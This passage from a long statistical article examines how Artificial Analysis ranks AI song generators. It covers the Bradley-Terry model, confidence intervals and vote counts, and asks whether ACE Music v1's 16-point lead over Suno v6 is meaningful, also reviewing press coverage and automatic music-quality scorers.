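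Music companies get less information they could use to tune their models for the test. When Artificial Analysis generates a song through a provider's service, the provider could in principle save the prompt and later tune its model for similar ones, but it would not learn which song won. Artificial Analysis replaces some of its image prompts every month to prevent such tuning, but it does not give a schedule for music.

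Unequal exposure is less of a concern, because models on the November vocal board received nearly equal numbers of votes. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while those from Reka, a small company, appeared in at most 3.3%.

### Payment and independence

In its statement of independence, Artificial Analysis promises to take no money for a listing or a favourable result, which clearly addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. If the firm keeps this promise, ACE could not have bought first place, and neither Suno nor Google could have paid to keep ACE out of the ranking.

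The statement does not cover payment for other services. Testing companies can earn a lot from the firms they rank. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached an annual rate of $100 million. Artificial Analysis has an enterprise section on its website and mentions "ongoing work with leading model labs" in its image methodology. It does not say there whether the labs pay for it, or whether they include any music companies.

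Nothing suggests that a business relationship affected the vocal board, but readers have to trust Artificial Analysis on this because they can't recount the votes. Arena publishes part of its data and the code for its rankings, and has kept a public log of changes to its method since July 2025, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A similar log at Artificial Analysis could have recorded when and why public votes stopped counting, if they ever counted.

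## Turning votes into scores

Artificial Analysis turns the votes into points with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each song generator one strength and uses two generators' strengths to calculate the chance that one beats the other. Ernst Zermelo published the method for chess in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

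### Fitting strengths to votes

If two models have strengths a and b, both positive numbers, then

chance that A beats B = a / (a + b)

A model with twice its rival's strength should win two votes in three. Only the ratio matters, so doubling every strength changes nothing.

Suppose listeners cast 100 votes on each pair of three models. A beats B 52 times, A beats C 70 times, and B beats C 68 times. A has 122 wins in total, B has 116 and C has 62. For any trial values of a, b and c, the formula gives the probability of getting exactly these votes, which statisticians call the likelihood. If the votes are independent, the probabilities multiply:

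likelihood = (a/(a+b))⁵² × (b/(a+b))⁴⁸ × (a/(a+c))⁷⁰ × (c/(a+c))³⁰ × (b/(b+c))⁶⁸ × (c/(b+c))³²

Maximum likelihood estimation, the method that Artificial Analysis names, picks the strengths that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm, differentiating with respect to a and setting the result to zero gives

122 = 100 × a/(a+b) + 100 × a/(a+c)

The left side is the number of votes A won, and the right side is the number it should win according to the formula. B and C have similar equations. The best strengths therefore make every model's expected wins equal its actual wins.

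The equations have no general solution that one can write down, because each strength depends on the others. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, describes how Zermelo solved them by repetition. Rearranging the equation for A gives

new a = 122 / (100/(a+b) + 100/(a+c))

In general, one divides a model's total wins by a sum over its opponents, where each term is the number of votes between the two models divided by their combined strength. Starting with every strength at 1, one updates all of them and repeats until they stop changing. Converted to points, with C held at 1000, the example goes like this:

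| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 1 | 1118 | 1109 | 1000 |
| 2 | 1141 | 1129 | 1000 |
| 3 | 1145 | 1132 | 1000 |
| 4 | 1146 | 1132 | 1000 |

Further rounds change both scores by less than half a point. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) explain in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that Zermelo's procedure always reaches the answer if there is one, but can be slow. Newman found a different rearrangement that is over a hundred times faster in some cases. With 13 models, either method takes a computer very little time.

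The model strengths have a finite solution only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, at least one model in each group has beaten a model in the other. For example, a model that won every vote would have infinite strength. This is a problem for small tournaments, but hardly for a board with about 3,000 votes per model.

The final strengths are about 2.32 for A, 2.13 for B and 1 for C. They predict that A beats B 52.1 times, A beats C 69.9 times and B beats C 68.1 times, which is very close to the actual votes. Real results may fit less well, because the 13 models on the 3 November vocal board form 78 pairs and the Bradley-Terry model describes them all with 12 adjustable numbers.

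### From strengths to points

To get chess-style points, one takes the natural logarithm of the ratio between a model's strength and that of a reference model, then multiplies it by a constant:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × ln(strength / reference strength)

The constant is about 173.7, so every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead is expected to win 51.4%. In the example, ln 2.32 is about 0.84, and multiplying this by the constant puts A 146 points above C.

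The value of 173.7 is an inference for the music boards, because Artificial Analysis says only that it rescales the strengths to an "Elo-like range". Its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes the same kind of fit for synthetic voices, with scores on the standard Elo scale. The sizes of the confidence intervals, worked out below, also point to this value.

The board calls its scores Elo, but it doesn't calculate them as chess federations do, by adjusting two players' ratings after each game. Ratings calculated that way depend on the order of the games and on how large an adjustment the organisers allow. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on a comparison of rating systems in which Elo rankings varied a lot with such settings. The Bradley-Terry model has no such settings, and the researchers thought it could be the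 best choice for large datasets with comparisons spread evenly across models, a description that fits the vocal board well.

### The anchor and comparisons between boards

Votes measure only the differences between models, so someone has to fix one score. On the vocal board, Artificial Analysis fixes MiniMax Music 3.0 at 1000. If it had fixed Suno v6 at 1000 instead, every score on the 3 November board would have been 144 points lower, but the order and the gaps would have been the same. MiniMax Music 3.0 has no confidence interval because its score is 1000 by definition. Listeners' votes still don't measure its strength more exactly than any other model's, and this uncertainty carries over into the other scores.

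For the same reason, scores can be compared only within the same board. Mureka V9's 1177 points on the older instrumental board do not put it ahead of ACE Music v1, and it scored only 1063 on the vocal board of 3 November.

Scores can also jump between versions of the same board. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* gave the image generator GPT Image 2 (high) 1339 points. A later copy gives it 1171. A new anchor, or different rivals, prompts and voters, can change a score while the generator stays the same, so the 168-point drop doesn't mean that its pictures got worse. For the same reason, subtracting last year's top score from this year's doesn't show whether song generators have improved.

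### Where the margin of 18 points comes from

Another 300 votes on A, B and C would probably split differently. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If Artificial Analysis repeated the voting many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score, provided the calculation's assumptions hold. In the example, A's interval would extend about 60 points on either side of its score, so its 14-point lead over B would be very weak evidence that listeners prefer A.

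The vocal board has far more votes, and the number of votes alone is enough to approximate its usual margin of 18 points. The statistical information a vote provides about a model's log-odds is p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of winning that vote. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) adds this up over a model's votes and uses the inverse of the total as an approximate variance.

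Each vote in a near-even match provides about 0.25 units of statistical information, so 3,100 votes provide about 775. The standard error is 1/√775, or 0.036 in log-odds, which equals 6.2 rating points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 12 points.

That would be right if the strengths of all the other models were known exactly. But a score is a difference from the anchor, and the anchor's strength is just as uncertain. Combining two errors of equal size multiplies the margin by √2, which gives 17. A more exact formula, for t models with N votes each, spread evenly over all opponents, is

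variance of the difference between two models = 8(t − 1) / (tN)

With 13 models and 3,100 votes, the variance is 0.0024 and the margin is 16.6 points. The board's margin is slightly larger, at 18 points. Some difference is expected, because lopsided matches provide less information than even ones and Artificial Analysis may not spread the votes evenly over opponents. On its image boards, for instance, it sometimes pairs models with similar scores more often.

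The agreement supports the inferred conversion factor of 173.7, since multiplying the log-odds by 400 instead would have produced a margin of about 38 points. The later copy of the image board provides a second check. Its leader had 13,645 votes and a margin of 9 points, and the same calculation gives about 8 if the anchor had a similar number of votes. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

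The formula also gives the margin for the gap between two models when neither is the anchor. If all models have similar numbers of votes, this margin is about the same as the one printed beside each score. Combining two margins of 18 as if the errors were independent gives 25, which is too large because both scores contain the same error from the anchor, and subtracting one score from the other cancels it.

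### The October 2026 revision and the Range column

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates scores and intervals. The intervals now include the uncertainty in every other model's rating. Judging by the calculation above, leaving out that uncertainty would produce a margin of about 12 points on the vocal board, so a narrower interval on an older copy of a board does not necessarily mean there were more votes.

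Artificial Analysis also changed the Range column, which lists the places a model could plausibly hold. On an overall board, the range now comes from simulating the full leaderboard. The company does not give the details, but the usual method is to draw thousands of sets of scores compatible with the votes, rank the models in each set, and discard the places each model rarely takes. If someone filters the board by genre, the range is based on each model's confidence interval instead.

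Arena uses a simpler rule for its chatbot rankings. A model's best possible rank depends on how many models have intervals entirely above its own, and its worst on how many have intervals that reach above its lower end. This rule can produce different ranks from Artificial Analysis's method. On 3 November, Suno v6-mini's interval ran from 1114 to 1150 and Mureka V9.5's from 1084 to 1120. These overlap, so Arena's rule would rank v6-mini first to third and Mureka V9.5 second to third. Artificial Analysis listed v6-mini as first or second and Mureka V9.5 as third only. Its stricter result is reasonable, since the 30-point gap between the two models is well above the margin of error for the difference.

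Even a simulated range can be too narrow. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes between ranges that each have a 95% chance of being right and wider ranges that have a 95% chance of all being right at once. A reader who looks up the range for whichever model ranks first has chosen that model because of its result, and may need the wider kind. Artificial Analysis does not say which kind it publishes.

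### One strength for every situation

The Bradley-Terry model gives each song generator the same strength in every match, but a generator may write excellent pop and poor jazz. If it wins 60% of pop comparisons and 40% of jazz comparisons against a rival, which of the two ranks higher depends on the mix of prompts. Artificial Analysis gives every combination of use case and capability equal weight on its image boards, but does not say how it weights genres for music.

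A single strength also predicts votes less well when the two options are similar. The economist Gérard Debreu illustrated this in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music. Listeners compare them on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more often than its general appeal suggests. When listeners compare either recording with a different piece, the choice is a matter of taste.

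*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes to test whether scores predict the results between similar models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. The log-odds were on average 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted for two versions of the same model, and 1.26 times as large for different sizes of one generation. However, correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

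The vocal board has several such families, including Suno v6 and v6-mini. A multiplier of 1.26 would raise Suno v6's expected share of the direct votes between those two from 51.7% to 52.2%, too little to matter here. ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 come from different companies, so this error affects their comparison only indirectly.

### Circular preferences

The formula also cannot reproduce circular preferences, whatever scores the models are given, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes. If listeners preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 60 votes to 40, every model would have 100 wins out of 200. All three would score 1000, the same as if listeners had no preferences.

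A milder case is more relevant to a first place. When the number of votes on each pair stays the same, the scores depend only on each model's total wins, as Hamilton and colleagues explain. Suppose the votes in the worked example had gone differently:

| Pair | Original votes | Changed votes |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 52–48 | 48–52 |
| A against C | 70–30 | 74–26 |
| B against C | 68–32 | 64–36 |
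| Total wins (A, B, C) | 122, 116, 62 | 122, 116, 62 |

The scores are still 1146, 1132 and 1000, but B now beats A when listeners compare them directly. A ranks first because it does better against C than B does. So a model can lead the vocal board without beating the second-place model in direct comparisons. The board shows no head-to-head results, so a reader can't tell whether this happened with ACE Music v1 and Suno v6.

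*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) offers a test that splits preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. Even if the test finds a cyclic part, preferences go in a circle only when that part outweighs the other. Artificial Analysis could run the test because it has the required results for each pair, which outsiders lack.

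### Votes that are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities in the likelihood is correct only if the votes are independent, and on the vocal board they probably are not. The same evaluators vote repeatedly, and each model has one song per prompt, which many evaluators may hear. If ACE Music v1 happened to generate a weak song for one prompt, that song could lose a dozen comparisons, and the calculation would count these as a dozen separate pieces of evidence.

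The effect on the margin can be large. Suppose each song appeared in 10 votes and the results of those votes had a correlation of 0.1. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large by the usual formula for clustered data, and a margin of 18 points would become about 25. These numbers are invented because the real correlation is unknown. Collecting more votes on the same songs would narrow the printed interval but not remove this problem, because measuring how a model does on new songs requires new prompts.

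Bakshi and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena votes varied more than independent votes would, with a variance 1.71 times as large as expected in the 2024 data and 1.13 times in the 2025 data. Part of the excess variance may come from a poor fit rather than from dependence between votes. Similar factors on the vocal board would raise the 18 points to between 19 and 24.

Artificial Analysis's warning about correlated votes on its image boards also covers votes on the same prompt. The firm repeats the warning for video but not for music, although it says it uses the same rating method for all three. It already uses a correction in its pronunciation test for synthetic voices, where several reviewers judge each word or phrase. It could do something similar for music, because it knows who cast each vote. This is harder for researchers who use Arena's public data, which does not identify voters,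 according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026).

### How few votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader of a leaderboard. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing just two moved the second-place model to first. In both votes, that model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th.

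MT-bench, a smaller chatbot test, was much more stable, and changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully written questions may explain this. They also found that a ranking is easier to overturn when the scores are close, so the gaps between MT-bench's six models may explain part of the difference.

Both numbers describe a worst case, in which someone picks the most damaging votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated this kind of search on seven datasets, including basketball and tennis results. Changing the same number of votes at random barely affected the rankings. Swapping two models so that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took, on average, 13 times as many changes as swapping their order alone. A reader who treats overlapping intervals as a possible tie is therefore much harder to mislead than one who looks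 only at the order.

By a rough estimate from the margin formula, reversing one direct vote between two models on the vocal board changes the gap between them by about 0.4 points. Erasing ACE's 16-point lead would therefore take about 40 reversed votes, or 0.2% of the total. That is far more than two, but few enough that a slightly different panel of evaluators might have produced a different leader.

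*Whose Gold?* (2026) compared two groups of people who had judged the same items. The groups reached opposite verdicts on 29.8% of the items but ranked the six models in the same order. On a board of ten models, however, the same amount of disagreement changed the ranking with a probability of 0.86. The vocal board has more than ten models, and several of its scores are only a few points apart. Artificial Analysis regularly compares the rankings from its paid panel with those from public voters for its speech boards. It also has public votes for music but does not mention making the same comparison.

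## How large the lead over Suno v6 and the other generators was

ACE Music v1 finished 16 points ahead of Suno v6, which means it should win about 52.3% of the votes between them. Chance alone could produce a gap that small, although ACE is still more likely to be the model listeners prefer. ACE's leads over the remaining models are too large for chance to explain easily.

### The scores

Chinese press reports from November give ACE's score but not its margin of error, vote count or range of possible ranks. The other scores in this table come from Artificial Analysis's vocal leaderboard as shown on 3 November, before ACE joined, so the table combines scores from two dates. The range for each lead assumes that ACE has about as many votes as the other models and therefore the same 18-point margin of error.

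| Model | Score | ACE's lead | 95% range of the lead | ACE's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE Music v1 | 1160 | – | – | – |
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 16 | −2 to 34 | 52.3% |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 28 | 10 to 46 | 54.0% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 58 | 40 to 76 | 58.3% |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 97 | 79 to 115 | 63.6% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 109 | 91 to 127 | 65.2% |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 112 | 94 to 130 | 65.6% |
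| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 144 | 126 to 162 | 69.6% |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | 160 | 142 to 178 | 71.5% |
| Melodia v3 | 964 | 196 | 178 to 214 | 75.6% |

Four more models, all versions of Eleven Music or MiniMax Music, scored between 990 and 1002.

Combining scores from the two dates makes almost no difference at the top. *登顶全球第一* (2026), an article by the technology outlet 机器之心 on the Chinese news portal 网易, listed the top four models together on 20 November. Suno v6 and v6-mini had the same scores as on 3 November, and Mureka V9.5 had lost one point. The lower scores probably changed little too, because a new model affects the others mainly through their head-to-head votes with it, which would be a small part of each model's total.

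### What a 52.3% share of the votes means

A share of 52.3% is about 23 votes out of 44, with Suno v6 winning the other 21. Someone who tried both models on a few prompts could easily get the opposite result. If each vote were an independent draw at these odds, ACE would win at least two of three comparisons 53% of the time, most of 11 comparisons 56% of the time, and most of 101 comparisons 68% of the time. The three pairs of songs that 量子位 offered its readers therefore demonstrated blind listening well but could hardly show which model was better.

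ACE Music v1 and Suno v6 also look similar when measured against the whole field. If evaluators compared each of them equally often with all the other models, ACE should win about 66.4% of its votes and Suno v6 about 64.2%, a difference of roughly 70 wins with 3,100 votes each.

By the standards of this board, though, 16 points is not tiny. The 3 November copy includes several versions of the same products, so it shows how much a new version usually gains:

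| Older version | Newer version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mureka V9 | Mureka V9.5 | 39 |
| Eleven Music v2 | Eleven Music v2.5 | 14 |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | MiniMax Music 2.6 | 8 |
| Eleven Music | Eleven Music v2 | 3 |
| Lyria 3 Pro | Lyria 3.5 | 3 |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | MiniMax Music 3.0 | 2 |

ACE's lead over Suno v6 is larger than five of these six gains and slightly larger than the 12-point gap between Suno's flagship and the free v6-mini. Most of the differences in the table are themselves within the margin of error, so several of the newer versions may be no better than the ones before them.

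The same share of votes can arise in two ways. Listeners might find the two songs about equally good on nearly every prompt, with a slight preference for ACE each time. Or they might agree strongly about each pair, but prefer ACE's song on 52% of the prompts and Suno v6's on 48%. In the first case, a user could choose either service and hardly notice the difference. In the second, it would be worth making each song with both and keeping the better one. Artificial Analysis would need to publish results by prompt to show which case is closer to the truth.

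Evaluators can't vote for a tie, so those with no preference have to guess, which also makes the lead look smaller. If, hypothetically, 40% of the votes between ACE and Suno v6 were guesses that split evenly, ACE would need 53.8% of the remaining votes to reach 52.3% overall. Even with that much guessing, the two models would be close among listeners who had a preference.

### Whether the lead could be a tie

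Suno v6's 95% confidence interval on 3 November ran from 1126 to 1162, so ACE's score of 1160 lies just inside it. This is a reason for caution about ACE's lead, but the interval describes Suno v6's lead over the anchor, MiniMax Music 3.0, not the gap between ACE and Suno v6.

For comparison, Eleven Music v2.5 had the same lead over the anchor, at 1016 points to 1000. Artificial Analysis gave an interval of 998 to 1034 for its score. Because the anchor's score is fixed, the interval for the lead runs from 2 points behind the anchor to 34 points ahead, which includes a tie.

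If ACE has a similar number of votes, the calculation for ACE and Suno v6 gives nearly the same answer. ACE's lead is then between about −2 and +34 points, which corresponds to 49.7% to 54.9% of the votes. At the usual 95% standard, the results are consistent with listeners liking the two models equally, or even slightly preferring Suno v6.

ACE's 16-point lead is smaller than the 18-point margin of error, but it is still evidence that ACE is the better of the two models. That margin corresponds to a standard error of about 9.2 points, so the lead is 1.74 standard errors. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. For someone who favoured neither model beforehand, the votes make it about 96% likely that ACE is better, provided the margin is right.

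Whether 96% is enough depends on the decision. A person choosing one service for a new project could reasonably start with ACE. A wrong choice would matter little, since even at the unfavourable end of the interval Suno v6 would win only 50.3% of the votes. A journalist who wants to report that ACE has beaten Suno's best model needs firmer evidence, because that claim is false if the true gap is zero.

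### Why the separate intervals exaggerate the doubt

Two models can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap. Intervals of this width overlap or touch unless the scores are more than 36 points apart, which is twice the margin for the gap itself. If ACE's score had the same margin as the others, its interval would run from 1142 to 1178 and overlap Suno v6's between 1142 and 1162.

Combining the two margins of error as if they were independent gives a lead between −9 and +41. This range is also too wide, because both scores include the anchor's error, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

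If MiniMax Music 3.0 had won extra votes by luck, and this had lowered every other model's rating by 5 points, correcting for it would raise ACE to 1165 and Suno v6 to 1149. The lead would still be 16 points.

The better estimate therefore uses only the chance errors in the two models' own results. Each result has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the combined standard error is 9.2 points, which gives the range of −2 to +34.

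The top score can also be too high, because a model is more likely to come first if luck has raised its score, but the effect here is small. The 13 scores of 3 November have a standard deviation of 57 points, far more than the 6.5 points that chance contributes to each, so most of the spread between the models is real. A standard correction, which pulls every score slightly towards the average, would reduce ACE's lead by less than half a point.

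### The range of places ACE could hold

The 3 November results suggest which places ACE could hold in Artificial Analysis's simulation of the board. Lyria 3 Pro was 15 points behind Mureka V9, which ranked fourth, but could still have placed fourth itself. MiniMax Music 3.0 was 16 points behind Eleven Music v2.5, which ranked seventh, and could still have taken that place. The original Eleven Music was 17 points behind v2.5 and could have placed no higher than eighth.

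The limit in that part of the leaderboard was therefore close to 16 points. The limit varies because a model's chance of reaching a place also depends on how many close rivals it has to pass. Suno v6 has only ACE above it, so it should reach first place in the simulation more easily than MiniMax Music 3.0 reached seventh.

If ACE has as many votes as the others, the board would probably list it as first or second. Suno v6 could then be anywhere from first to third, since v6-mini is only 12 points behind it. v6-mini would be very unlikely to place first, because ACE leads it by 28 points.

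### How ACE's vote count affects the result

All of this assumes ACE has about 3,100 votes, and it may have fewer. ACE was new to the board in November, and Artificial Analysis does not disclose how many votes a model needs to appear there. On the older instrumental board, Artificial Analysis gave Suno V4.5 a margin of error of 20 points with 965 votes and Mureka V8 a margin of 13 points with 3,130 votes.

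The table below shows how the result changes with ACE's vote count, assuming Suno v6 still has about as many votes as it had on 3 November. The last row uses the invented example from the previous section, in which similar votes on the same songs made the variance 1.9 times as large.

| ACE's votes | Assumption about the votes | 95% range of ACE's lead | Chance that ACE is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
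| 1,000 | Independent | −10 to +42 | 89% |
| 3,100 | Independent | −2 to +34 | 96% |
| 6,000 | Independent | 0 to +32 | 98% |
| 3,100 | Correlated | −9 to +41 | 90% |

ACE would need more than about 5,300 votes for the whole range to lie above zero. It seems unlikely to have had that many, because it had just joined and no model on the 3 November board had more than 3,337. The chances in the last column are again based on having no earlier reason to favour either model.

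ACE is the likelier leader in all of these cases. But the range of 49.7% to 54.9% is probably too narrow, because it doesn't account for correlation between votes and may be based on too high a vote count for ACE. A published interval and vote count for ACE would remove some of this uncertainty.

### How many votes would settle the question

The vocal board has too few votes to measure a 16-point gap reliably, and its current result is inconclusive. If ACE's true lead were 16 points, a board with about 3,100 votes per model would show a lead clearly above zero only 41% of the time.

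Researchers often plan a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference they are looking for. To do that at the usual 95% standard, the true gap has to be 2.8 times the standard error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the 95% threshold, and 0.84, which provides the 80% chance. For a 16-point gap, the standard error must fall to 5.7 points:

16 / 2.8 = 5.7

The error is now about 9.2, which is 1.6 times too large. It shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the board needs about 2.6 times as many votes, or about 8,000 per model.

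Votes between ACE and Suno v6 alone would answer the question much faster. If p is the share ACE truly wins, the number of direct votes needed is

n = 2.8² × p × (1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

With p at 0.523, this gives about 3,700 votes. By comparison, bringing all 14 models to 8,000 votes each would take 56,000 votes in total, since each vote counts for two models.

The number needed rises quickly as the gap gets smaller:

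| True lead | Expected share | Votes per model on the full board | Direct votes between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 54.3% | 2,300 | 1,050 |
| 16 points | 52.3% | 8,000 | 3,700 |
| 8 points | 51.2% | 32,000 | 14,800 |

This is why the 3 November board could separate v6-mini from Mureka V9.5, which were 30 points apart, but could not separate the two Suno models. It also means 8,000 votes might not be enough to separate ACE from Suno v6, because the measured lead of 16 points is only the best estimate. If the true lead is 8 points, the test needs four times as many votes.

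Artificial Analysis probably has only a few hundred direct votes between the two models. If its 3,100 votes are spread evenly over ACE's 13 opponents, about 240 are against Suno v6. On their own, these would measure ACE's share of the vote with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, far too wide to detect a 2.3-point advantage. They also provide only about a seventh of the information about the gap, and the rest comes from how the two models did against the other generators.

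The firm could keep its existing data, including the indirect evidence, and add to it. About 2,300 more direct votes would bring the standard error down to 5.7 points, if the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes well. Collecting them would take about 13 hours of listening at the minimum of ten seconds per song. Playing both three-minute songs in full each time would take 230 hours, which is still feasible for a paid panel.

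There is a case for relying only on direct votes between ACE and Suno, even though that requires more votes. A model can lead the overall ranking without winning the direct comparison, which is more relevant to a customer choosing between the two.

Such a test would be more convincing if the evaluators heard songs from many new prompts and the firm decided on the number of votes in advance. If the firm instead checked the result repeatedly and stopped as soon as one model was clearly ahead, it would declare a winner between two equal models more than 5% of the time.

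### How the press described the lead

The press coverage made the lead sound much more decisive than it was. 量子位 wrote in its headline that the Chinese newcomer had floored Suno, and stressed in the text that the lead was a full 16 points. It also quoted a user on X who wrote "R.I.P. Suno". The article explained the blind voting correctly but did not mention a margin of error, so readers could not tell whether 16 points was a lot.

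网易 pointed out that ACE's 16-point lead was larger than the 12 points between second and third place. This is weak evidence because those 12 points could also be due to chance. On 3 November, Artificial Analysis had listed both Suno v6 and v6-mini as possibly first or second. It would have been better to compare the lead with the 18-point margin printed beside nearly every score.

A DoNews columnist explained ACE's win in two conflicting ways. The writer first denied that it came from luck or normal movement on the leaderboard, and credited the company's years of work on singing synthesis and its musically trained team. Near the end of the column, the writer called the lead unremarkable, said the win was partly chance, and added that ACE still had work to do to surpass Suno completely. The second explanation fits the votes better. Experience and talent may explain how ACE became good enough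 to compete for first place, but they don't show that a 16-point gap isn't due to chance.

Suno's flagship model should win nearly 48 of every 100 votes against ACE Music v1. "R.I.P. Suno" was presumably a joke, but a ranking of songs doesn't measure how a business is doing. According to 网易, by February 2026 more than 100 million people had used Suno, over 2 million were paying for it, and its annual revenue was about $300 million.

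## What other tests found, and what may explain the preference

Outside Artificial Analysis, the only published comparison that includes ACE Music v1 seems to be a journalist's set of three song pairs. Other tests cover Suno v6, and one covers symbolic planning, the technique that ACE's admirers credit most often. Any explanation of ACE's success therefore relies on indirect evidence.

### The instrumental board

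DoNews reported that Suno v6 led the instrumental board with 1148 points. It gave no score for ACE Music v1 and did not say whether Artificial Analysis had entered it. If ACE was on the board, it ranked below Suno v6, but if it wasn't, Suno's first place doesn't show which of the two makes better instrumental music. 量子位's reporter used ACE's service to generate background music for a restaurant, so it can make instrumental music.

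An instrumental score for ACE would help explain its vocal ranking, because instrumental tracks have no singing or lyrics. If ACE trailed Suno v6 badly on the instrumental board, its voices or lyrics would be the likely reason for its success on the vocal board. A lead on both boards would suggest a more general strength, such as composition. Rankings by genre would also help, but neither DoNews nor 量子位 gave ACE's place in any genre.

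Models can rank in a different order on the instrumental and vocal boards. Google's Lyria 3 Pro was 17 points ahead of the newer Lyria 3.5 on an older copy of Artificial Analysis's instrumental board, but 3 points behind it on the vocal board of 3 November.

The older copy also put Mureka V9 six points above Suno V5.5, which contradicts 量子位's statement that no model had beaten Suno's newest flagship. However, six points are arguably too few to count as a win, because the margins of error were 17 points for Mureka and 15 for Suno. These margins seem to leave out the uncertainty in the other models' scores, since the anchor had only 557 votes and including its uncertainty would have made them much wider. Combining the two margins puts Mureka's lead between −17 and +29 points, with about a 70% chance that listeners really preferred it to Suno.

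ACE's lead over Suno v6 has better support than Mureka's first place, at about 96% if ACE has as many votes as the other models. But the range for ACE's lead also includes zero, so if Mureka's first place is considered a tie, ACE's lead over Suno v6 should be too.

### What automatic scorers measure

Programs can score thousands of songs without any listeners. They measure different things:

- SongEval and the newer SongBench take a recording and estimate how people would rate it. SongBench gives seven ratings, for musicality, melody, arrangement, structure, instruments, mixing and vocals.
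- MuQ-MuLan turns a recording and a written description into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. A high score means that the music fits the description.
- Speech recognition software transcribes the singing, and a second program counts the wrong speech sounds.
- Fréchet audio distance compares a whole collection of generated tracks with a collection of real music, so it can't rate a single song.

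Researchers have to check these programs' scores against people's choices because the programs have no preferences of their own. Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale at ETH Zurich in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*. They assembled 500 prompts of three tags each, such as "electronic, ambient, experimental", and generated one track per prompt with each of 12 models, 6,000 in all.

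The survey used 100 of the prompts and added real recordings with the same tags. For every pair of tracks for the same prompt, listeners chose which clip they preferred and which fitted the tags better. This produced 15,600 comparisons from more than 2,500 people. Suno v3.5 won by a wide margin, and listeners also preferred Suno v3 and Udio to the real recordings.

The metric that agreed best with listeners' preferences was a version of Fréchet audio distance based on a network trained on music. Other versions usually put Riffusion, an early open model, in last place, although listeners rated it higher.

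The clips were 10 seconds long and had no vocals, so the study can't show how well software judges a full song. The models it tested also ranged from early research systems to commercial products. A metric can agree with listeners across that range just by separating weak models from strong ones. Readers comparing the top models on the vocal board need a metric that can rank strong models correctly, which is harder.

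### Suno v6 on WildSongBench

WildSongBench is a newer test from *YuE2*, the paper on an open song generator of the same name. It has 192 requests from real users, about half in Chinese and half in English. Each model also gets the lyrics, so its skill at writing them does not affect the result. *YuE2* tested 15 other systems, generating two takes per request and keeping the one with fewer errors in the sung words. It tested its own model the same way and again choosing from eight takes, for 17 settings in all.

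Suno v6 averaged 6.556 on SongBench, below Suno v5, v5.5 and v4.5. YuE2 averaged 6.732 with two takes and 6.963 with eight, the highest of the 17 settings. But when the developers asked trained listeners to compare songs blind, Suno v6 did better against YuE2 than any other system did. The listener columns below give each system's share of the overall preferences against YuE2, counting a tie as half for each side.

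| System | SongBench average | Share against YuE2, two takes | Share against YuE2, eight takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mureka 9 | 6.938 | 51.6% | 51.0% |
| Suno v5 | 6.872 | 54.2% | 49.8% |
| Suno v5.5 | 6.715 | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Suno v4.5 | 6.700 | 44.4% | 36.6% |
| Suno v6 | 6.556 | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Suno v6-wild | 6.420 | 48.8% | 52.5% |

The rank correlation between SongBench's order and the listeners' is 0.14 for the first column of shares and −0.37 for the second, where 1 means the orders are identical and −1 means one reverses the other. Six systems are too few to show that the scorer is useless, but it did not rank the listeners' favorite first.

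YuE2's top score is also partly due to how its developers chose each song from eight takes. They looked first for a high SongBench musicality rating, then for a good fit to the request, then for accurate lyrics. Choosing songs by a scorer's ratings raises their results on that scorer even if people like the songs no better. YuE2's share of listeners' preferences, averaged over the six commercial systems, hardly changed, from 48.0% with two takes to 48.4% with eight.

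HeartMuLa, another open model, had the highest SongEval score of all the systems, but its developers had used SongEval to select training data. That makes SongEval a poor measure of HeartMuLa's quality, though the model may still be good.

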